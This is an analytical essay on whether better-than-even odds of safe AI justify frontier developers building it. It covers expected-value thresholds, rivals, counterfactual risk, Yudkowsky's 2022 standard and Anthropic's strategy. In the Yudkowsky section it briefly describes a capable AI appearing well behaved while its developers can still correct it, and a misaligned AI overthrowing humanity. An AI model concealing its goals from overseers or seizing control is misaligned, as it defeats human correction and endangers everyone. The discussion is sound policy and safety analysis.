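# Whether better than even odds of safe AI justify building it

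## The argument and where the 50 per cent comes from

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best-known frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models of their time. In 2023 their chief executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. All three companies have kept building, and people inside and outside the industry have argued ever since about what could justify that. One common answer is that a company should carry on if it is more likely than not to build advanced AI safely and if others would build it anyway.

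Catastrophe here means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. A safe outcome means that someone builds advanced AI and no catastrophe follows. Much depends on alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably for systems more capable than people. Researchers informally use p(doom) to mean a person's overall probability that AI causes catastrophe. The proceed threshold is the lowest probability of a safe outcome at which a given argument permits a developer to keep building. The answer just described sets it at 50 per cent, and most of what follows is about whether the rest of the argument supports that number.

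### The premises

Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI that works as intended would bring very great benefits.
2. This company will more likely than not build it safely.
3. If this company does not build it, others will.
4. So this company should go on building.

No frontier developer is known to have published a rule in those words. The 50 per cent in premise 2 is a reconstruction that tries to put a number on something people usually express more loosely. The other premises are easy to find in public. NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* lists three reasons why the laboratories continue despite their own warnings. The first is that the benefits outweigh the risks, which adds a judgement to premise 1. The second is that nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building some, just as nobody can fully test a spacecraft on the ground. The third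 is that a company expects someone else to get there even if it slows down, so it would rather get there first and be the responsible one. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in 2026, similarly said that colleagues there believe nobody else will act responsibly and the job therefore falls to them, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, supplied an early and very simple version of the argument in his words and actions. In October 2024 he told an investment summit in Riyadh that AI had a 10 to 20 per cent chance of going bad. He was raising billions of dollars for xAI at the time, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) noted in *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*. "Going bad" is vaguer than catastrophe, but Fong, in *Musk highlights existential threat amid headlong race for AI*, reports that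 Musk gave the same range in a 2026 interview with the editor of The Economist for the chance that autonomous systems and robots annihilate humanity. The implied reasoning is that a probable and very large good outweighs a less probable disaster, regardless of what rivals do.

In premise 2, "build it safely" has to cover the whole development of advanced AI, because a company that applies the test separately to each new model can pass every time while the overall odds of avoiding catastrophe fall below even. Suppose each model in a series has a 95 per cent chance of causing no catastrophe, independently of the others. The probability that fourteen models all avoid catastrophe is then 0.95 to the fourteenth power, or about 49 per cent.

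The argument also depends on an unstated premise, that the company's rivals would build AI less safely than it would. Premise 3 is only that others will build, which does not justify a company that is less careful than they are. With the missing premise added, the test is whether the company would be safer than its rivals. Premise 3 belongs to that test. Premise 2 belongs to a separate test, whether the odds of safe AI are better than even, and only that test uses the figure of 50 per cent.

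### A bet against having no advanced AI

Take first the case without rivals. Let s be the probability of a safe outcome if the developer proceeds. Let G be the value of a safe AI future, and L the size of the loss from catastrophe. The zero point of the scale is the world as it would go on without advanced AI (a reference point, which carries no suggestion that the present world is worthless). The expected value of proceeding, meaning the average of the two outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is

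sG − (1 − s)L

If nobody else builds, abstaining is worth zero. So the developer should proceed when the expression above is greater than zero, which rearranges to

s > L / (G + L)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to G. It is 50 per cent if the loss equals the gain, 90 per cent if L = 9G, and 99.9 per cent if L = 999G. A threshold of "more likely than not" therefore depends on the value judgement that catastrophe would be exactly as bad as safe AI would be good.

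That claim is easier to judge if G and L are measured against W, the value of the present world and whatever future it has without advanced AI. Extinction loses all of W, so L = W. If L = G, safe AI would double the value of what humanity would otherwise have. If L = 9G, it would add about 11 per cent, and if L = 999G, a tenth of one per cent. None of these is obviously absurd. Somebody who expects AI to end poverty and disease might put G at several times W, and at G = 4L the threshold falls to 20 per cent. Somebody who thinks that life is already mostly good, and that extinction would also take away every later generation, will put the threshold much nearer to 99.9 per cent.

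Legal theorists reached the same formula through standards of proof, and the phrase "more likely than not" is familiar largely because of the law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* starts from the two mistakes a court can make, convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one. Convicting minimises expected harm when the odds of guilt exceed the harm of the first mistake divided by the harm of the second. If convicting the innocent is nine times as bad, the court needs a probability of guilt above 0.9. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, which is the usual reading of the civil standard, the preponderance of the evidence. Treating the mistakes as equal makes sense in a civil suit over a sum of money, because wrongly taking it from one party is about as bad as wrongly withholding it from the other.

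The encyclopedia entry gives a second argument for 0.5, which does not assume that the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. It is that a threshold of 0.5 minimises the expected rate of wrong decisions, whatever the mix of cases. This is a real advantage for a court system that decides thousands of cases. The argument is much weaker for a developer, who faces something close to a single decision and has more reason to care how bad a mistake would be than how often mistakes of any kind occur.

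Doctors make decisions with unequal benefits and harms every day. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* shows that a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating when the probability of disease is 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. This equals H/(B + H), the developer's formula in different notation. The resulting thresholds vary widely. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, clinicians may treat malaria even when it is not very likely, because it kills quickly, but want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion. A uniform 50 per cent rule would withhold the malaria drug from patients who need it and give chemotherapy to many people without cancer.

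The formula can also be used to start from a person's probability and find the values that would justify acting on it. Proceeding beats having no AI when L/G is less than s/(1 − s). If catastrophe is the only alternative to a safe outcome, Musk's 10 to 20 per cent puts s between 0.8 and 0.9, so proceeding is justified only if the loss is less than four times the gain at 0.8, or nine times at 0.9. In terms of W, safe AI would have to increase the value of everything by more than a quarter if s is 0.8, or by more than a ninth if s is 0.9. Many people who work on AI would readily accept that. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50 per cent (Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*), and with an estimate like that, the gain has to be at least as large as the loss.

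### When rivals will certainly build

Premise 3 replaces the alternative. If the developer abstains, the world does not stay at zero, because somebody else builds. Let b be the probability of a safe outcome in that case. If rivals are certain to build, b is also the baseline, the probability of a safe outcome when this developer abstains and the rest of the world carries on. Abstaining is now worth bG − (1 − b)L. Subtracting this from the value of proceeding leaves

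(s − b)(G + L)

G + L is positive however anyone weighs the stakes, so the sign depends only on the first bracket, and the test is s > b.

The values cancel, so two people who disagree completely about how bad extinction would be must still agree on what to do if they agree on s and b. The 50 per cent threshold no longer applies either. A developer with a 20 per cent chance of a safe outcome passes if the rivals' chance is 10 per cent, while one with an 80 per cent chance fails if the rivals' chance is 85 per cent. A company convinced of premise 3 therefore doesn't need premise 2, and can't rely on it to justify building.

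Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, derives a similar cancellation in a formal model of two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all the intellectual work people do. Each player chooses when to deploy. A disaster would strike winner and loser alike, so the harm appears in both players' payoffs and drops out of the condition that determines when each one deploys. The players therefore deploy as though there were no risk. Tan calls the range of conditions in which they do so despite an expected loss, with the risk counted, the "suicide region". Tan finds that this region is wider when the disaster would be more harmful.

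The resemblance is limited, though. When the loss from disaster cancels out in Tan's model, the private prize for coming first remains. In the developer's argument, everyone shares G and L, so the remaining term is a difference in safety. The argument therefore describes a company that, unlike Tan's, would step aside for a safer rival. The formula assumes that a real developer would do this, which may not be true.

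The argument now depends entirely on the claim that s is greater than b, which some people deny. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher at the University of Louisville, responded to Musk's estimate by telling Business Insider that the true figure was much higher. In remarks that The News International also carried, he added that fear of competitors was no reason to build, because uncontrolled superintelligence is "equally bad, no matter who makes it come into existence". If nobody can control superintelligence, the character of the company that builds it makes no difference, so s equals b and the test s > b fails.

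### When rivals might build

Certainty about rivals is a strong assumption. A frontier developer that stopped would remove one of a handful of serious contenders, and the others might run out of money, meet regulation or lose interest. So let r be the probability that rivals build advanced AI if this developer abstains, and let b keep its meaning as the probability of a safe outcome if they do. With probability 1 − r there is no advanced AI and the world stays at zero. Abstaining is then worth r times (bG − (1 − b)L). Setting this equal to the value of proceeding and solving for s gives the general threshold:

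s > (1 − r) · L/(G + L) + r · b

This threshold is an average of the two earlier ones, weighted by r. It equals the threshold for the bet against having no AI when r = 0, and the threshold for the comparison with rivals when r = 1.

Suppose a developer thinks catastrophe would be nine times as bad as safe AI would be good, and gives rivals an 80 per cent chance of building AI and a 40 per cent chance of doing it safely if they build it. The first term is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and the second is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, which add up to 50 per cent. This is probably the most respectable way to arrive at "more likely than not", since it does not require believing that extinction is only as bad as safe AI is good. But it depends on three separate judgements, and changing any one of them changes the result.

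| L/G | r, chance that rivals build | b, their chance of a safe outcome | Proceed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 50% |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 65% |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 74% |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 42% |
| 999 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 52% |

If rivals have only a 50 per cent chance of building, the threshold rises to 65 per cent. If they are still 80 per cent likely to build but have a 70 per cent chance of doing so safely, it rises to 74 per cent. A developer with s at 60 per cent should proceed in the first row and stop in the next three, even though its own work is the same in all four.

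The last two rows show that when rivals are 80 per cent likely to build, raising L from 9G to 999G raises the threshold by only two points. Even an infinite L could not push it above 52 per cent. Debates over the argument often turn into debates about how much extinction matters, but that question has very little effect on the answer when rivals are likely to build. The other two quantities have far more effect. Starting from the first row, each ten-point change in b moves the threshold by eight points, and each ten-point change in r moves it by five.

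Yampolskiy's position also looks stronger here than it did when rivals were certain to build. If AI is equally likely to be safe whoever builds it, then s = b, and r cancels out of the general formula as long as it is less than 1. Building is then justified only if s > L/(G + L), the same condition as in the original bet against no AI. Any chance that the rivals might not build therefore restores the first threshold in full, at 90 or 99.9 per cent. Premise 3 does not lower that threshold for a developer who cannot claim to be safer than the others.

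### Absolute and counterfactual risk

The two tests rest on two ways of measuring risk. Absolute risk is the probability that a developer's own system causes catastrophe, whatever others do. Counterfactual risk, which company policies often call marginal risk, is the difference that the developer's choice makes to the world's total probability of catastrophe. In the simplest model, where the first advanced system determines the outcome for everyone, absolute risk is 1 − s. If the developer stays out, the probability of catastrophe is r(1 − b), so counterfactual risk is (1 − s) − r(1 − b).

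Absolute and counterfactual risk can lead to opposite conclusions. If a developer's s is 20 per cent and its rivals, who are certain to build AI anyway, are at 10 per cent, its absolute risk is 80 per cent, far more than any safety engineer would accept. But its counterfactual risk is minus 10 points, so by this measure it is making the world safer. If the developer is instead at 80 per cent and its rivals are at 85, its absolute risk is only 20 per cent, but its counterfactual risk is plus 5 points, so by the same measure it is making the world less safe.

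The developer in the first row of the table is exactly at the threshold, with s at 50 per cent. If it abstains, the world has a 48 per cent chance of catastrophe, a 32 per cent chance of safe AI and a 20 per cent chance of no advanced AI. If it proceeds, catastrophe and safe AI each have a 50 per cent chance, so its counterfactual risk is plus two points. It breaks even only because it also adds 18 points to the chance of safe AI, which exactly offsets the added risk when L = 9G. A developer can therefore pass the expected-value test while raising the world's risk of catastrophe, and a company that defends itself by its counterfactual risk alone should use a threshold of 52 per cent.

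Established safety practice relies on the absolute measure. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how industries such as nuclear power use a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. As an illustration, the paper defines unacceptable risk as a chance of one in ten million or higher per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. This limit is several orders of magnitude stricter than any the 50 per cent argument would impose, even though such an event is far milder than catastrophe in the sense used here. Competitors' behaviour does not change the standard, so a nuclear operator cannot get a licence by showing that another plant is less safe.

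Defenders of the counterfactual measure answer that whether people live or die depends on the world's total risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) moved the company in this direction. Earlier versions committed it to reducing its models' absolute risk to an acceptable level whatever others did, while the current one gives priority to the combined risk from all developers.

Choosing the baseline is the difficult part. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, define marginal risk as the difference from a chosen baseline, and warn of a "boiling frog" effect when that baseline shifts. If every developer compares its next model with what is already on the market, each release can look like a small addition to risk, and then becomes part of the baseline for the next. Ten releases that each add one percentage point raise absolute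 risk by ten points, even though nobody approved a ten-point increase. The formula above avoids this problem only if b describes a world in which the developer permanently stops, and if nobody resets b after each release.

### What the formula leaves out

The general threshold assumes that the developer must choose now between building and never building. A developer could also wait and use the time to raise s, so a system that passes the test today might still be the wrong thing to build this year. The formula also takes r and b as given, although the developer's own conduct affects both. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), for example, holds that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Finally, the formula adds up gains and losses across everybody alive, whether or not they have agreed to the gamble.

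The test depends heavily on s and b, and nobody has a record of past cases from which to calculate them. Uncertainty alone does not change the test. A developer who thinks s is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3 should use the average, 0.6. Bias, however, can lead to the wrong decision. The same people estimate both quantities, and they are likely to overestimate s and underestimate b, because staff who doubted their employer's methods would tend to leave and each company, as NDTV notes, doubts its rivals' judgement. Suppose the true values are s = 0.50 and b = 0.55, so the developer should stop. If it overestimates s by ten points and underestimates b by ten, it compares 0.60 with 0.45 and concludes that it has a duty to continue. Every company in the race can reach that conclusion at once, even though at most one of them can be the safest.

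An estimate somewhat above one half can also be fragile, even when it is stated precisely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Norman Fenton and Martin Neil's reconstruction of the case against Sally Clark, an Englishwoman accused of murdering her two infant sons. Using the evidence heard at trial, they calculated that the probability of guilt was about 70 per cent, which is below the criminal standard but well above even odds. When they added one fact that came to light for the appeal, that one of the boys had shown signs of disease, the probability fell to less than half of one per cent. The arithmetic was sound both times. A developer's estimate of s may depend just as heavily on tests that nobody has thought to run, and the missing fact could emerge after the decision can no longer be reversed.

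The problem is worse with several developers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even developers who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe, and that the least cautious may then determine the outcome. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several parties can act alone, the most optimistic one acts, and its estimate is more likely than the others to be too high. If five developers assess a system that falls below the threshold, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of wrongly judging that it passes, the probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. With ten equally careful developers, it is 89 per cent.

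## Eliezer Yudkowsky's even-odds standard of 2022

Eliezer Yudkowsky is one of the most pessimistic people in the field, and also one of the few to have written that even odds are good enough. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its work on the theory of alignment. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a post on the online forum LessWrong, gives 43 numbered reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. The even-odds standard appears in one of three remarks that he placed before the list to prevent misunderstanding.

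Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept a powerful AGI if somebody could build one that carried out one decisive engineering task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He was answering people who thought he wanted perfection, and said he was not asking for a proof of alignment, an AI with exactly human values, or certainty that the AI would not kill everyone. Read literally, his standard is extremely permissive, since a system certain to kill 900 million people would meet it. In the same paragraph he set an even lower bar, writing that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment".

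A billion deaths is milder than catastrophe in the sense used here, because most of humanity would survive. A system that just meets the standard therefore has at least an even chance of avoiding extinction, and probably a better one. Yudkowsky was also describing odds he would be glad to take, and he might have accepted much worse ones. He didn't expect anyone to end up with a risk near 50 per cent. He thought almost all the difficulty was in getting the risk of extinction below near certainty, and that a developer who managed that could probably get it under 5 per cent with slightly more effort.

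### Pivotal acts

In Yudkowsky's standard, the decisive task matters as much as the percentage. His reasoning starts from how quickly the technology spreads. GPUs, the chips that AI runs on, are everywhere, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He estimated that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If all the large developers held back together, they would only postpone the danger, because weaker and weaker groups would become able to build the same thing. The one exception he allowed was a complete worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software.

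Yudkowsky argued that the first developer with a powerful enough AGI has to use it to stop everyone else from building an unaligned one. He calls this a pivotal act. Building a harmless system is not enough, because a sponge is also harmless, he wrote, and building one does not prevent Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. His usual example of a pivotal act is burning all the GPUs in the world, which he did not advocate and offered only as a slight overestimate of how powerful the act would need to be. He also argued that no weak pivotal act exists, because any system that can stop every other AI project can also do enormous harm, and if people could stop those projects without such a system, they could do it now.

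He attached this condition because other developers could follow with worse odds. Suppose a developer has a 50 per cent chance of building its own AGI safely but does nothing to stop others, and a single rival follows with a 1 per cent chance of doing so safely. The probability that the world survives both is 0.5 × 0.01, or half of one per cent. A pivotal act prevents later attempts, so the 50 per cent applies to the whole development of AI, as premise 2 requires.

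Without such an act, Yudkowsky put humanity's chances close to zero, and most of his list explains why. Engineers usually solve hard problems by failing and trying again, but if a system able to kill everyone failed seriously, no one might be left to try again. Developers therefore have to train an AI while it is too weak to be dangerous, and hope its good behaviour survives a large jump in its abilities. He expected that it wouldn't, partly because a capable system with other goals would have reason to appear well behaved for as long as its developers could still correct it. Better tools for inspecting an AI's internal workings would not be enough either, he wrote, because if Google DeepMind discovered that a system was planning to kill people and refused to run it, Facebook would still destroy the world two years later.

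### The same bar with a different baseline

Yudkowsky gave no figure for the baseline, b, but 0.01 fairly represents "roughly certain" doom. If rivals are certain to build, a system with s = 0.5 passes the test s > b by 49 percentage points. A system with s = 0.02 would also pass, so on these numbers even odds are far above the threshold for proceeding.

Somebody whose b is 0.8 should reject the same system, because launching it would raise the world's risk of catastrophe from 20 per cent to 50. Some people who worry about AI hold views close to this. The blogger Scott Alexander puts the overall chance of doom at 25 per cent, in an exchange reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026). That figure is not quite a baseline, since it also covers futures in which the most careful developer carries on, but it suggests a b much nearer to 0.7 than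 to 0.01. Anyone with Alexander's outlook who adopted Yudkowsky's standard would be accepting worse odds than they already have.

The bar also depends on how likely rivals are to build AI. Suppose that b = 0.01 and that catastrophe is nine times as bad as safe AI is good. By the general formula, a 50 per cent chance of a safe outcome is then enough only if rivals have at least a 45 per cent chance of building AI when this developer abstains. Below that, the chance that nobody builds advanced AI is high enough that an even chance of extinction is not worth accepting. An effective worldwide ban would therefore remove the case for the bargain Yudkowsky offered in 2022.

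A Lawfare review of a later book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, gives some reason to doubt that b is so close to zero. It finds that their case for extinction depends on three questions they have not settled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. If the pessimistic answer to each question has a 70 per cent chance of being right, and the three are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 34 per cent and b is 0.66. For b to fall to 0.01, each chance would have to be about 99.7 per cent. Yudkowsky would probably deny that the questions are independent, since in his view the same superhuman ability that makes alignment so hard also makes a takeover easy. That is a reasonable reply on the first two questions, but it is less convincing on the third, which is partly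 about what people will do while AI is still weaker than they are.

### Why today's companies do not meet it

A company that put its odds of building safe AI at 60 per cent might take the 2022 passage as permission. Yudkowsky would reply that its odds are nowhere near that high. In 2022 he wrote that the field was not on course to get the chance of killing everybody below certainty. On the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares write in *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* that they don't think any team using anything like modern methods could build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, without causing a catastrophe.

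That makes s about as low as b, as in Yampolskiy's position, so if there is any chance that rivals might not build, the company faces the same threshold as it would if the alternative were no AI. A company with a 1 per cent chance of a safe outcome would not meet that threshold unless it thought safe AI would be at least 99 times as good as catastrophe would be bad.

The 2022 standard also requires evidence. Yudkowsky asked for "justifiable cause to believe" that the system would not kill everyone, so a chief executive's confidence is not enough. The system must also be able to perform a pivotal act, which no frontier developer has announced as its plan. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026), a pseudonymous outsider, guesses from Anthropic's conduct that the company intends to race to the most capable AI it can control, spend its lead on alignment research and then gamble on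 a pivotal act. CA23 expects the lead to last less than a month.

By 2024 MIRI had come to give policy and communications a higher priority than research, according to its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, and one of its aims was an international agreement among the major governments. The 2025 book calls for unprecedented collective action, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. In a podcast for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Bateman and Soares (2025) discussed Soares's proposal that the United States, China and other countries band together to stop superintelligence. Yudkowsky had written that collective restraint only buys time, but he had made an exception for a complete worldwide halt, which an international ban is an attempt to bring about.

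### A third option

Most developers do not accept that s is near zero, so Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from the companies' own figures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a civilisation-level catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares write on the book's website that even if the danger were that low, people should be urgently looking for a third option besides never building and rushing ahead. They add that a company that thinks it has to rush ahead because others already are should be begging world leaders to end the race.

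Amodei told Congress that AI models of the near future should be treated like cars or aeroplanes, useful machines that can kill if badly designed. Yudkowsky and Soares call the comparison disingenuous from someone with his estimate of the risk.

They do not dispute premise 3. In their view, companies that cut corners are often competitive. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing played down a flaw in the 737 MAX's flight controls before two crashes that killed 346 people, yet both remain among the largest companies in their industries. A reckless AI company could just as easily reach superintelligence first. They object instead that the argument for building leaves out an option.

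The omission can matter a great deal. Suppose again that L = 9G, that a company has s = 0.8, which is within Amodei's range, and that its rivals are certain to build with b = 0.7. Building is worth 0.8G − 0.2 × 9G, or −G, and abstaining is worth 0.7G − 0.3 × 9G, or −2G. Building is better than abstaining, but a halt that everybody observed would be worth zero, which is better than either.

Someone who thinks L and G are equal gets a different result. For them, building at s = 0.8 is worth 0.6G, which a permanent halt would give up. A temporary halt might still be worthwhile. If developers used the time to raise s to 0.95, building afterwards would be worth 0.9G, minus any losses from the delay.

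### Asking for a halt while building

A company can beg world leaders to end the race while continuing to race, and in 2026 several companies did something close to this. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request for the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the call. Both also said they had paused work over safety concerns, then resumed it with new safeguards, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026).

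The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* reported that Amodei called for an industry-wide effort to slow down in September 2026, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed. Axios published an article that month titled *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

The companies were still asking for less than Yudkowsky and Soares want. *Pacing the Frontier* seeks the means to slow AI development, and Amodei proposed a slower pace. At the end of November, Amodei wrote in an essay that stopping or pausing was "both infeasible and undesirable" (discussed in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

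But suppose a company did ask for a complete halt, and kept building until governments imposed one. It would have followed the advice on the book's website for a company in its position. The objection needs another premise to show that the company should also stop building.

That premise could be a moral one. Mowshowitz calls building something that might kill everyone "deontologically evil", meaning it breaks a moral rule whatever its consequences, and rejects the excuse that somebody else would do it anyway. He allows that a person might sometimes have to do it regardless. Anyone who treated the rule as absolute would not need the third option, because they would think the company had to stop even if a halt were impossible.

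Alternatively, the premise could be that building makes a halt less likely. The reaction in September partly supports this. Vice President JD Vance said that the companies already had the power to prevent bad outcomes: "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." National Review suspected that Amodei and Altman stood to gain from regulation that entrenched their companies. Both responses would be harder to make to a company that had already stopped. Lifland argues that an early pause would also show China that the United States was serious. But President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson cited competition with China as a reason against restrictions, and it would do little to change their minds if one American company stopped.

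The effect would also have to be large. In the earlier example, building is worth −G, abstaining −2G and a halt zero. If a company that asks for a halt while building has a 10 per cent chance of getting one, its position is worth 0.9 × −G, or −0.9G. Stopping first is better only if it raises the chance of a halt above 55 per cent, which is a lot to expect of one company.

A pause that the company can reverse needs to raise the chance of a halt by much less to be justified. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a version in which the company resumes training if others do not pause in response. If a failed attempt lowered s only from 80 to 78 per cent, the outcome would be worth −1.2G, and the pause would be justified if it raised the chance of a halt from 10 per cent to more than 25.

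Yudkowsky and Soares think the company is no safer than its rivals. If they are right, it sacrifices no safety by stopping, so any increase in the chance of a wider halt is reason enough to stop. The greater the safety advantage a company believes it has over its rivals, the more its stopping must raise the chance of a wider halt before that chance gives it a reason to stop.

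## Anthropic's case for staying at the frontier

Anthropic's case for building advanced AI depends on its claim to a safety advantage over its rivals. Former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explained why people who feared advanced AI were developing it.

Anthropic's main reason for staying at the frontier was research. It argued that some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and so be impossible to study properly on small models. Some safety methods also work only with large models. And if large models turned out to be very dangerous, the company expected that only people with access to them could produce convincing evidence of the danger.

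Anthropic recognised that this kind of safety research could speed up a dangerous technology. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and at first kept it for safety research, then released Claude once the gap with the best public systems had narrowed. This was an early use of counterfactual risk, since a new model adds less danger when similar ones are already on the market.

### Three scenarios and no threshold

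Anthropic described three scenarios for how hard alignment would be, without committing to one. In the optimistic scenario, existing methods are largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is a real possibility, but enough scientific and engineering work can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

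Anthropic described a different role for itself depending on how hard alignment turns out to be. If alignment is easy, its safety work mostly brings AI's benefits sooner, and it might turn to helping governments with the social risks. If alignment is hard but solvable, its role is to find the dangers and spread safe ways of training AI. Anthropic expected its work to matter most in this case. If alignment is unsolvable, its role is to collect the evidence and raise the alarm so that the world's institutions can prevent the development of dangerous AI. Anthropic added a "near-pessimistic" case, in which the right course might be to halt AI progress while safety research catches up.

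A company can follow these instructions only if it knows which scenario it is in. Anthropic gave no probabilities for the three, and didn't say how probable the pessimistic scenario would have to be for it to stop. Suppose that going ahead carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in the optimistic scenario, 20 per cent in the intermediate and 95 per cent in the pessimistic, and that a company gives the scenarios probabilities of 30, 50 and 20 per cent. Its total risk is then about 29 per cent, and nearly two thirds of that comes from the pessimistic scenario, even though the company thinks it the least likely. If bad news makes the pessimistic scenario more probable and the other two shrink in proportion, a safe outcome becomes less likely than not once the pessimistic scenario passes about 45 per cent. A company that required a 90 per cent chance of a safe outcome couldn't go ahead on these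 numbers even if it ruled out the pessimistic scenario, because the other two would still leave a risk of about 13 per cent.

Anthropic wrote that it should always act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had sufficient evidence that it was not. It has treated this as a reason to be careful while building, though read strictly it is a presumption against building, much like the one nuclear regulators apply. The company also noted that the worst scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. If so, the evidence that should stop it from building could arrive too late.

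### Why Amodei rejects the dice

Anthropic's leaders have been more willing to give numbers. In 2023, Amodei put the chance of a civilisation-level catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. In July 2025, Ben Mann, another co-founder, put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 0 to 10 per cent. If everything short of those outcomes counts as safe, Amodei's range implies a 75 to 90 per cent chance of safe AI, and Mann's implies at least 90 per cent. Both are far better than even odds. But someone who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as safe AI is good would prefer building advanced AI to going without it only if the chance of safety were above 90 per cent, and Amodei's most optimistic figure is exactly 90.

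Both ranges are estimates for a world with Anthropic in the race, so neither settles the comparison with rivals. The test s > b also requires an estimate for a world in which Anthropic has dropped out. If the risk there were also 10 to 25 per cent, the company's presence would make no difference to it.

Amodei has become wary of such figures. When CNN's Anderson Cooper asked him in September 2026 for a probability of extinction, he answered that a fixed percentage makes the danger sound like "a roll of the dice", when it is very low if people take the right paths and higher if they take the wrong ones (IBTimes Australia, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*). Amodei (2026) based the company's case on this point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November. He argued that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model,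 how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, and that with the right choices it can be very small.

This is a good objection to treating p(doom) as a fact of nature, but estimating the risk still requires a probability because nobody knows which choices people will make. Suppose the risk is 2 per cent if the industry and governments choose well and 40 per cent if they choose badly. Someone who gives them a 60 per cent chance of choosing well should put the total risk at about 17 per cent, and someone who gives them a 90 per cent chance should put it at about 6 per cent. Anthropic controls its own choices but can only influence everyone else's. From inside one company, much of the risk therefore behaves like chance, even though it depends on other people's choices.

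### The race to the top

Amodei answers that Anthropic influences everyone else a good deal. He calls this the "race to the top". He wrote that it means showing that responsible practices are possible and then using competition to spread them, not building safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind.

The main example Amodei gives is recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that after a few such conversations, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the press sometimes apply similar pressure.

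The argument changes what the company has to show. Let a be the chance that Anthropic builds the decisive system before its rivals do, and suppose rivals are certain to build if it drops out. The chance of a safe outcome if Anthropic stays is

s = a × (chance its own system is safe) + (1 − a) × (chance a rival's system is safe, with Anthropic in the race)

Suppose rivals would have a 70 per cent chance of a safe outcome without Anthropic, and its example raises this to 75 per cent. Suppose also that Anthropic has a 30 per cent chance of being first, and that its own system would have only the original 70 per cent chance of being safe. Then s, the overall chance of a safe outcome, is 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 0.75, or 73.5 per cent. That is above the 70 per cent baseline, so Anthropic passes the test without any technical advantage. This is its best reply to people like Yampolskiy, who think it makes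 no difference who builds the system.

However, the margin is only 3.5 points, and Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback. The race to the top works better for a company in the lead, but leading also speeds up the whole field. If that left everyone less time for safety work and lowered every developer's chance by four points, Anthropic's presence would leave the world slightly worse off.

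Anthropic has some evidence of influence. Within months of Anthropic's first safety policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, as Anthropic (2026) noted in a review of the policy's record. The same ideas have since informed laws in California, New York and the European Union. In 2026, OpenAI followed Anthropic again by promising to let outside evaluators work inside the company. These policies and promises show that rivals copy Anthropic, but they fall far short of showing that the copying has made catastrophe five points less likely.

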